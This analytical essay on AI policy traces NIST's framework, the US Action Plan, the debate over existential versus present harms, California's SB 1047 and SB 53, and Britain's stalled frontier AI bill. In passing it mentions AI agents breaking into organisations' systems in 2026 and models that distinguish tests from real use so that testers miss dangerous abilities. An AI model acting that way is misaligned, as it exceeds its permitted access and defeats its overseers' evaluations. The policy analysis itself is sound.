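The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which rates countries on how well their AI policies protect human rights and democracy, has made complaints as well as proposals. In March 2023 it asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. By July the commission had opened an investigation into OpenAI that covered privacy and false statements about people, but it didn't stop the releases.

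These requests partly overlap with those of the safety groups. Requiring a company to prove its system is safe before selling it is close to requiring a licence. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also promotes the Universal Guidelines for AI. This 2018 text is mostly about rights, but it directly addresses loss of control by obliging an institution to terminate a system if people can no longer control it.

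### From a comment to NIST's framework

NIST published the comments it received, so anyone can compare Brown's wording with the agency's. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), released about four months after his comments, repeats most of his opening passage, including two separate 20-word runs that are identical.

NIST's changes made the passage milder. NIST replaced Brown's "catastrophic or even existential risks" with "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks". He asked for the alignment of increasingly powerful "advanced or general" systems, and NIST kept only "advanced". It also removed both of his uses of "proactively".

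NIST issued a first full draft in March 2022. *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) found no statement in it that clearly corresponded to the earlier passage. The draft did mention large-scale harm to the financial system and risks that might grow later. But the researchers, all affiliated with UC Berkeley, thought this was too little for models such as GPT-3, because many products rely on the same model and one fault could affect several sectors at once. They asked NIST to restore the passage, and pointed out that doing so would not be unusual because the agency's own guidance on security risks already had a category for a "catastrophic adverse effect".

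Several other groups made similar requests that spring and summer. The Future of Life Institute again asked for emphasis on long-term, low-probability, high-impact outcomes. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, used its *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* to ask for more attention to catastrophic risks to society and a new guiding principle on alignment with human values. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, supported the Future of Life Institute's request in a post titled *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022).

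In August NIST published a second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which it said incorporated feedback. By then the agency had settled on a different sentence, which stated that AI risks can be near or distant, likely or unlikely, local or systemic, and minor or severe. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed this wording in its comments, and NIST kept it in the *Executive Summary* (2023) of the final framework, issued in January 2023. The sentence covers the risks Brown was worried about but gives them no priority over others.

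The final text is stronger than his request in one respect. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) says that when "catastrophic risks are present", companies should safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage those risks. But the framework is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so each company has to decide for itself whether, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe means a catastrophic risk is "present".

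So NIST adopted the subject of Brown's main request but changed its emphasis, and the final discussion of risk has no counterpart to his point about alignment. Brown also proposed two new characteristics for judging whether a system is trustworthy: "generality", or how wide a range of tasks it can do, and "loyalty", or whether it serves its user or someone else, such as the company that made it. Neither appears in the list of characteristics in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a public database of AI policy documents.

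Brown's other requests had mixed results. NIST asked organisations to track and communicate incidents but did not set up the shared database he wanted. He had also worried that NIST would leave out risks that were not yet well understood. The final framework partly addresses this concern by warning that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily low.

The framework has become somewhat more influential since then. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to companies that substantially follow NIST's related guidance on generative AI. NIST is also revising the framework. The Action Plan includes an instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but no such instruction about catastrophic risk.

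### The 2025 submissions and the Action Plan

The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its Action Plan, including several from AI companies. Anthropic asked for government testing of models for national security risks, tighter export controls on chips, better security at AI laboratories and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027. OpenAI wanted federal protection from state AI laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the government, and freedom to train models on copyrighted material.

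| Request | Who made it | What the plan of July 2025 did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models for national security risks | Anthropic | Gave the task to a federal centre | Adopted |
| Gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Told agencies to collect and share it | Adopted |
| Support open models | Alliance for the Future | Encouraged them | Adopted |
| Override state AI laws | Alliance for the Future, OpenAI | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules in some funding decisions | Altered |
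| Make chips prove their location | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Van Beek | Told agencies to explore it | Altered |
| Track job losses in each state | Van Beek | Created a research hub on AI and work | Altered |
| Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Van Beek | Encouraged information sharing and better response plans | Altered |
| Impose a moratorium and off-switches | Van Beek | Nothing | Ignored |
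| Create an AI whistleblower programme | Van Beek | Nothing | Ignored |
| Restrict exports of dangerous open models | Van Beek | Encouraged open models | Opposite |

The plan mostly adopted requests that served aims the administration already had, such as economic growth and competition with China. It left out nearly everything that would have restrained American developers. Van Beek had tried to make restraint attractive to the administration by presenting loss of control as a threat to presidential power and proposing that the White House Faith Office help shape AI policy. Officials still did not accept his main proposals, perhaps because they objected to new burdens on companies, whatever the reasons for them.

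The Action Plan's support for research on controlling AI systems is an exception. Brown asked NIST in 2021 to invest more in safety research. The plan included such research four years later, under a president from the other party, when many companies and scientists also wanted it.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The NIST concept paper is very clear evidence of borrowing, since two writers would almost never produce the same 20 words in a row by chance. But it shows only that someone at NIST found Brown's wording useful. The staff may already have intended to mention catastrophic risks. Brown also borrowed from officials, quoting a warning in 2020 White House guidance that an AI system's pursuit of its goals might diverge from what people intended.

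The Action Plan offers much weaker evidence. Officials received more than 10,000 comments, so almost any provision will resemble something that somebody requested. The proposal on chip location also had support in Congress, where members of both parties introduced bills in May 2025 to require location checks, after reports of chip smuggling to China. Officials could have taken the idea from the bills, the reports or the submissions.

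Groups also ask for things that governments already do or are likely to do, which makes their success rate look better. Janjeva and colleagues recommended in 2023 that Britain keep humans in control of its nuclear deterrent, but the Ministry of Defence had already committed to this in 2022. In Canada, Tessari L'Allié reports that the government adopted the top recommendations of his group's 2023 and 2024 papers, though this is the group's own account. The federal industry department (ISED) promises in its *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* to build infrastructure under Canadian control, much as he had requested in his 2025 paper. However, he notes that the 2024 budget had already committed 2.4 billion dollars to computing capacity and AI adoption.

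It is harder to tell whether advocacy influenced Representative Ted Lieu's bill on AI shutdowns. Van Beek called for compulsory off-switches in March 2025. Six months later Lieu took part in the forum that the Future of Life Institute co-hosted at the Capitol, and in July 2026 he and his co-sponsors introduced their bill. This sequence suggests influence, but OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and that news could easily have led a legislator to the same conclusion without the institute.

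## Does attention to future systems come at the expense of present harms?

Some of the strongest supporters of regulating AI companies think campaigns about advanced AI make regulation harder. They argue that warnings about future systems draw lawmakers, money and reporters away from people AI is harming now. This claim is partly about the public and partly about governments, and the two parts need different evidence, because a survey can show whether people have stopped caring about present harms but not whether a ministry has moved its staff.

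### The objection in the critics' own words

In March 2023, three days after the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a reply by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, "massive data theft" and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them responsible for what their products produce.

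Part of the objection is that a parliament can pass only so many technology laws in a term, and a regulator has a fixed number of staff. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Bender listed the present harms of wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They thought AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and dismissed the voluntary commitments the companies made at the White House in 2023 as toothless. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?*, a House of Lords committee took a milder view. It considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

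Critics also suspect that talk of extinction flatters AI developers, because warning that a product might end humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that such talk encourages investment, makes countries compete for the technology and so weakens the case for regulating it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives an example from GPT-4's system card, which describes the model's tests and failures. OpenAI included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the testers' prompts and interventions.

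The third complaint is that people already harmed by AI are neglected. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, wrote to Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) quotes their warning that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities most affected by AI. The letter, which UNI Global Union also signed, described a closed event about remote risks from systems built by the corporations that wanted to shape the rules. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

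Someone can accept all of this and still believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An executive who warns of one may attract investors and a summit invitation without making any model safer or helping a person arrested because of a faulty face match. The word "imaginary" became harder to defend after AI agents broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, but those breaches don't resolve the complaint about whose harms get attention. Both sides also worry about concentration of power.

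### Does talk of extinction cause the distraction?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, breaks the objection into causal steps. According to the objection, talk of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent, and these effects distract from present harms. The paper finds the evidence for these steps weak.

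For example, ChatGPT could have caused both the investment boom and the fears about where it would lead, in which case less talk of extinction would not have reduced investment. A government can also regulate discrimination during a boom. The paper's alternative explanation is a plausible argument about what might have happened, not a measurement. The paper also concedes to critics that executives who oppose regulation while offering to regulate themselves could certainly distract from present harms. But they could do the same by talking about economic growth, so the problem doesn't depend on talk of extinction.

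### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the claim holds for the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

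In each experiment, one group saw five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about immediate harms such as discrimination, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would respond to the subject and not to differences in style.

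Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings, in points on the scale. The adjusted P-value indicates how easily chance could produce a difference that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would look true by chance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

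| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
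| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or hardly changed, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from it. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

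The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study was larger and did not find the same fall. Its reported figures imply that the true effect there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall of 0.42. Chance does not easily explain this difference between the studies. One possible reason for it is that participants in the second study rated a single immediate harm, while those in the third rated all of them, which may have reminded them of the whole subject. This would matter because news readers don't usually see a list of present harms after an article about extinction.

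The experiments have other limits as evidence about the public. Participants saw one set of headlines, but the critics worry about years of coverage. The rating scales did not make participants choose between risks, so a participant could give every risk a 10. The first two studies asked about signing a petition or supporting AI policies, which would be closer to political action, but the article's main text reports only the ratings.

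Hoes interpreted the result cautiously, telling the University of Zurich in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, calling the distraction claim simply untrue, but ratings of headlines can't establish that.

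Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners who include staff of the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argue from their own work that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They say people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they hear about extinction. If they are right, such messages are too weak to draw public attention away from present harms, and groups worried about advanced AI have a practical reason to talk about those harms too.

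### What happens inside governments

People can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but a minister who finds parliamentary time for one bill takes it from another. The government's work could therefore shift towards future systems even if public concern about present harms stayed the same. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, treats the question of whether this happens as still open. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but does not accept that they settle how institutions choose their agendas, funding and expertise.

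*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, notes that advanced AI had come up in the White House, in Downing Street and at the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. This shows that advanced AI gained attention, but not that other issues received less. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage often matches existential themes. Showing displacement would also require evidence that reporting on discrimination or surveillance had fallen, or had grown more slowly than it otherwise would have.

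British spending gives the critics a better case. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help existing regulators, which deal with most present harms, prepare for AI. That was a tenth of what it had announced in 2023 for its taskforce on advanced models. The gap reflects the government's priorities, but it doesn't show that the regulators would have received more without the taskforce, because ministers might have spent the money on computing power instead. *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn’t Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concern about extinction has probably not taken resources from present harms. Many of the forum's readers already worry about existential risk, so independent confirmation would be useful.

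Governments have often addressed future systems and present harms together. The 2023 US executive order on AI combined reporting requirements for large training runs with sections on civil rights, workers and privacy. EU negotiators added duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act and, in the same negotiations, agreed to ban most emotion recognition at work and in schools. In 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which covers frontier models, and a law on companion chatbots within about two weeks.

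The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the duties for hiring tools when those for the most capable models already applied. The main reasons were missing standards and unprepared national authorities, not work on advanced AI, although the order looks worse for people harmed now. These examples also don't cover the bills that nobody had time to write, where critics would expect to find the damage.

The UK AI Security Institute is the clearest case of present harms losing attention to future risks, since ministers excluded bias from its focus when they narrowed its remit in 2025. But it is hard to attribute this to concern about extinction, because ministers justified the change on national security grounds and dropped "safety" from the institute's name.

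A stronger test would compare countries that created such institutes with similar countries that did not. Researchers could count how many staff equality and consumer regulators assigned to AI, and how many cases they brought, before and after 2023. If these numbers fell behind only in countries with an institute, the critics would have good evidence. They would have less reason for concern if the numbers grew at the same rate everywhere.

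### Proposals for common ground

Several researchers have tried to end the dispute by showing that the two sides need each other. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) argues that people worried about distant risks should take an interest in current policy because today's research directions, rules and collaborations could shape later outcomes. It adds that people working on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. An earlier paper, *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2018), suggested joint work on researchers' social norms, safer technical designs and policies for both the near and long term.

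*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse, even if nobody ever builds AGI. For example, a society that can no longer agree on basic facts may respond badly to a pandemic. The paper calls itself a first step and suggests that later research could estimate how likely such effects are.

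The weakness of this approach is that the exchange may be unequal, since a lawyer for someone wrongly arrested gains little from a forecast about 2040. Calling present harms risk factors can also suggest that they matter mainly because of what they might lead to, whereas the critics think a wrongful arrest matters whatever happens to humanity afterwards. Even if two problems are connected, governments still have to decide which one to assign limited staff to.

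Prunkl and Whittlestone tried instead to identify what the disagreement is about. They found that "near-term" and "long-term" mix together four questions, about capabilities, timing, certainty and extremity, all of which are matters of degree. The effect on privacy norms of applications that need a lot of data, for instance, involves current technology but may matter for decades, so people who think in terms of two camps can easily overlook it.

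Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the main conflict is between certainty and extremity, because the most extreme outcomes tend to be the least certain. This helps drafters, who can ask how much evidence a measure needs instead of whether it is "long-term". But the scheme doesn't settle which priorities should come first. Someone who believes society should help the worst-off first may still disagree with someone who wants to prevent the largest possible disaster, even when they understand each other perfectly. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that a diagram can't capture the reasons behind such disagreements, and that even placing an issue on it involves disputed assumptions.

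*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes that people concerned about present harms and people concerned about future systems agree on policies without having to agree on the reasons for them. Constitutional law calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and governments reached one when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas think the approach suits disputes that nobody can settle soon but where action is urgent. One of their examples is disinformation, which damages today's elections and could also leave a society less able to handle advanced AI. Others are military AI, the publication of research that people could misuse, and tools for surveillance and manipulation.

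Some historical cases suggest that experts have more influence on policy when they are united. Scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in 1975 and set common standards for research on recombinant DNA, and a fairly united group of experts helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a bitter public dispute in 2003 and arguably missed a chance to influence policy. Three cases are too few to show that unity causes success, and experts may also find it easier to unite behind policies that governments are ready to accept.

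Stix and Maas warn that an agreement of this kind can break down suddenly because the parties never worked out its limits. It can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and requires nothing of anyone. They therefore want any agreement to name a specific policy, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests.

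### Which measures serve both aims?

Based on their advice, the table shows whether there is common ground on each of seven measures that appear often in strategies, laws and lobbying.

| Measure | Aim it serves | Why | Where the aims compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Both | It can record wrongful arrests and fraud as well as break-ins by AI agents | The definition of an incident; staff who read the reports |
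| Independent audits | Both, if the law requires both kinds of test | Auditors can check for discrimination and for weak safeguards | Auditors' time; the list of required tests |
| Liability | Both, but mainly present harms | Victims can claim for losses they can prove | Rules on proof and limits on damages |
| Public testing capacity | Both, depending on the remit | The same laboratory can test many kinds of model | Engineers, computing power and the remit itself |
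| Bias audits | Present harms | They compare how a system treats different groups | Staff, if one office also tests advanced models |
| Compute thresholds | Advanced AI | They select models that took the most computation to train | The clause on scope |
| Screening for biological misuse | Advanced AI, and biological attacks without AI | DNA suppliers can check orders for dangerous sequences | Little, because it needs biologists |

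Some measures, such as bias audits, address only present harms. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects members of different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. This result is useful to a rejected applicant, but the audit does not test whether the model behind the tool could break into a computer network.

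A compute threshold has the opposite limitation. A hiring tool may need very little computation and still discriminate against thousands of people. This causes no conflict if the threshold applies only to duties meant for the most capable models. But if drafters use it to define the scope of the whole law, they exempt the small systems that do much of the present harm. Separate scope clauses for advanced AI and present harms avoid this conflict with almost no drawback.

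Competition for staff is harder to avoid. If examining a new frontier model takes ten people three months and a bias audit takes two people one month, one examination uses as much staff time as fifteen audits. An office that does both will be tempted to drop the audits whenever a powerful model comes out. A government can protect the audits by giving them a separate team and budget and by publishing how many tests of each kind the office completes. The government still has to decide how much to give each team, but outsiders can at least see the decision.

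Concerns about present harms and future risks overlap most in incident reporting, provided the law defines "incident" widely enough. A law that covers only deaths and very large financial losses would miss most discrimination. The EU AI Act avoids this for high-risk systems by treating breaches of fundamental rights law as serious incidents, alongside deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. A drafter could use similar wording and add unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. Reports of discrimination would probably far outnumber reports of break-ins, so each kind would need its own specialists, even if companies sent all reports to the same address.

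Measures that address both present harms and future risks can still leave some groups unheard. If only AI companies and security officials define what counts as an incident, the definition will probably leave out harms they rarely see. Legislators could require the agency to include trade unions and civil rights groups on the panel that drafts and revises the definition, and to explain publicly why it rejects any of their proposals.

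## What else keeps advanced AI out of strategies and laws?

A government can assign separate teams and budgets to present harms and advanced AI and still adopt no binding rules on advanced AI. Ministers may think the evidence is too weak, or fear that a rule would drive companies away. Parliament may never find time for a bill. Most countries have no developer of frontier models to regulate. Careful drafting can remove some of these obstacles but does little about others.

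### Waiting for evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but the difficulty comes more from the slow arrival of evidence than from a technology becoming hard to change.

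Evidence is scarcest for risks that depend on future capabilities, and waiting won't necessarily produce more of it. Developers have commercial reasons to keep important information private, and some models can now distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models, cited the lack of evidence. Several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. The same year, seventeen researchers published an essay arguing that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting policies that commit them heavily.

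Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they want. Existing research favours harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped lull engineers into neglecting safety warnings before the tenth. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the people who study AI, and Casper and colleagues point out that five of the essay's seventeen signatories had company ties that it did not disclose.

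Recent calls for evidence before acting on AI have been compared with similar calls in the tobacco debate, when a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that an industry can use such calls to stall, but not that everyone who makes them is stalling. Many AI researchers are genuinely unsure about the risks.

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with a system, for example by banning its release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register a model or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

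They list fifteen such measures, including risk assessments, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and documented shutdown procedures. In February 2025 they credited the EU with nine in full, and China and South Korea with three each. Canada, Britain and the United States each had one, a public institute for AI safety or security. No jurisdiction they examined let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

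Casper and colleagues probably understate the burden of mistaken registration when they call it "practically negligible". Registering a model takes little work, but an independent risk assessment of a frontier model requires scarce specialists, and a developer may have to reveal trade secrets. Still, the two sides now disagree less. The seventeen researchers returned to the subject with three others in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. They argue that policy should also help to generate evidence, and they treat disagreement among experts as a reason for officials to speed this up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, similarly calls for policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers.

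*Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Stanford HAI's article on the *Science* paper, adds that governments could help scientists form a consensus, including on what they don't know, but that deep divisions among AI researchers will make this difficult. Drafters can require reports now, without waiting for a consensus, and decide on bans and licences later, as long as the law specifies who will read the reports and when.

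### Disputes about AGI and its arrival

Some scholars think that AGI is the wrong subject for policy, however much evidence researchers collect. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". It attributes the illusion to three mistaken assumptions: that machine intelligence can become general without limit, that machines will develop desires of their own, and that superior intelligence brings physical power. On this view, AGI will not exist, and governments that prepare for it neglect existing digital systems.

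Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues more modestly that AGI is too poorly defined to guide research or policy. It cites a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 77 percent of the experts preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. This result concerns what researchers should try to build, and someone could prefer such systems because they expect AGI and fear it.

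Drafters can avoid much of this dispute by writing rules that name capabilities or events, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. Someone who considers AGI a myth could vote for such a rule, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is generally intelligent or "wanted" anything.

This doesn't help with forecasts, which affect how much a government spends and how soon. In a 2025 speech on the EU budget, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives a much wider range of dates.

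Forecasts from 2026 are just as far apart. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed specialists and people with strong forecasting records. On the website Metaculus, anyone can submit forecasts for two less demanding milestones.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
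| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Negele and colleagues, 2025 | AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausibly 2030 to 2040, or earlier |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

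The institute's two dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert considers 80 percent likely. Part of the 22-year spread comes from differences between the milestones, since a system could match most office workers long before it beat the best specialists in every field. But the spread is still large enough to justify opposite budgets. A finance minister who expects AGI in 2050 can reasonably put off building emergency computing capacity, while one who expects it in 2032 may already be late. Drafters can't resolve this disagreement, but they can tie the larger expenses to measured AI progress so that ministers don't have to agree on a date.

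### California's veto and its second attempt

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained some amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

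Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

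Newsom then turned to academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Eight of them had also signed the *Science* article. The report favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside risk assessment. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used much of this advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

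Newsom's objection about model size can't explain why he signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 kept the compute threshold and applies its fuller duties only to developers above a certain revenue, so it leaves out small, specialised models just as the vetoed bill did.

The bigger change was in what the law requires. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. The maximum fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for the fuller duties. The law doesn't require audits or a shutdown capability, and it doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. In Casper and colleagues' terms, California replaced a bill that mixed substantive and process regulation with one that is almost entirely process regulation.

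Company pressure probably contributed to the veto, but the public record doesn't show how much it mattered compared with Newsom's stated reasons. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before he signed it. The episode suggests that drafters can win over a reluctant government by starting with disclosure requirements, though the resulting law can't stop a company from releasing a model.

### Competition and voluntary promises in Washington

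In March 2026, the White House made legislative recommendations that could have undone California's work. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to keep states from regulating AI development. States would have kept general laws, such as fraud and child-protection laws. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies.

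The argument centered on competition. If every state writes its own rules, American developers may spend money on lawyers that Chinese developers can spend on research. That concern is reasonable, but Congress could address it with a single set of federal duties. The recommendations, which did not themselves change any law, called for national security agencies to have enough expertise to understand frontier models, but they proposed no mandatory tests or incident reports to replace those that states might lose.

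Six months later, after the summer's breaches, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would not violate any statute.

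Drafters can still build on the accord's promise of an outside auditor, which goes further than SB 53, which requires none. Companies that have accepted an auditor will find it harder to claim that a law requiring one is unworkable. Congress would have to specify details that a promise can leave vague, including who may act as an auditor, which documents they can see and what happens when they find a serious fault. Drafters can prepare these clauses, but only legislators can decide to pass them over the companies' objections.

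### The British bill that never arrived

In its June 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won the election, the King's Speech in July, which sets out the government's planned laws, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not list an AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would follow within a year. It would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and the AI Safety Institute more independent.

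By February 2025 ministers had postponed the bill, reportedly to stay close to the new American administration. In June Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year. Liz Kendall replaced him in September. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

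*Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a comparison of four countries for the Dutch foreign ministry, reports that Britain put several draft bills on hold, including one to create an AI Authority. It interprets the delay as an apparent attempt to please American investors. But the AI Authority bill is a private member's bill from the House of Lords, which a backbencher can introduce without the government's support. The government never published a draft of its own bill, so the delay is hard to blame on the wording.

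Adding copyright probably made the bill harder to pass. Musicians, publishers and technology companies were already fighting over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work, and a short bill covering a few developers would have to wait until that dispute was settled. Drafters can avoid this by putting duties on frontier models in a separate bill, or at least in a part that parliament can pass without the rest. Ministers' wish to stay close to Washington could still have held back a separate bill.

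A ministry's conflicting goals can add to the delay. Britain's technology department houses the AI Security Institute and would be responsible for the bill, but it also has to attract investment. Its Sovereign AI Unit has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their work with British industry, research and the public sector. The department would therefore have to impose duties on companies whose cooperation it wants.

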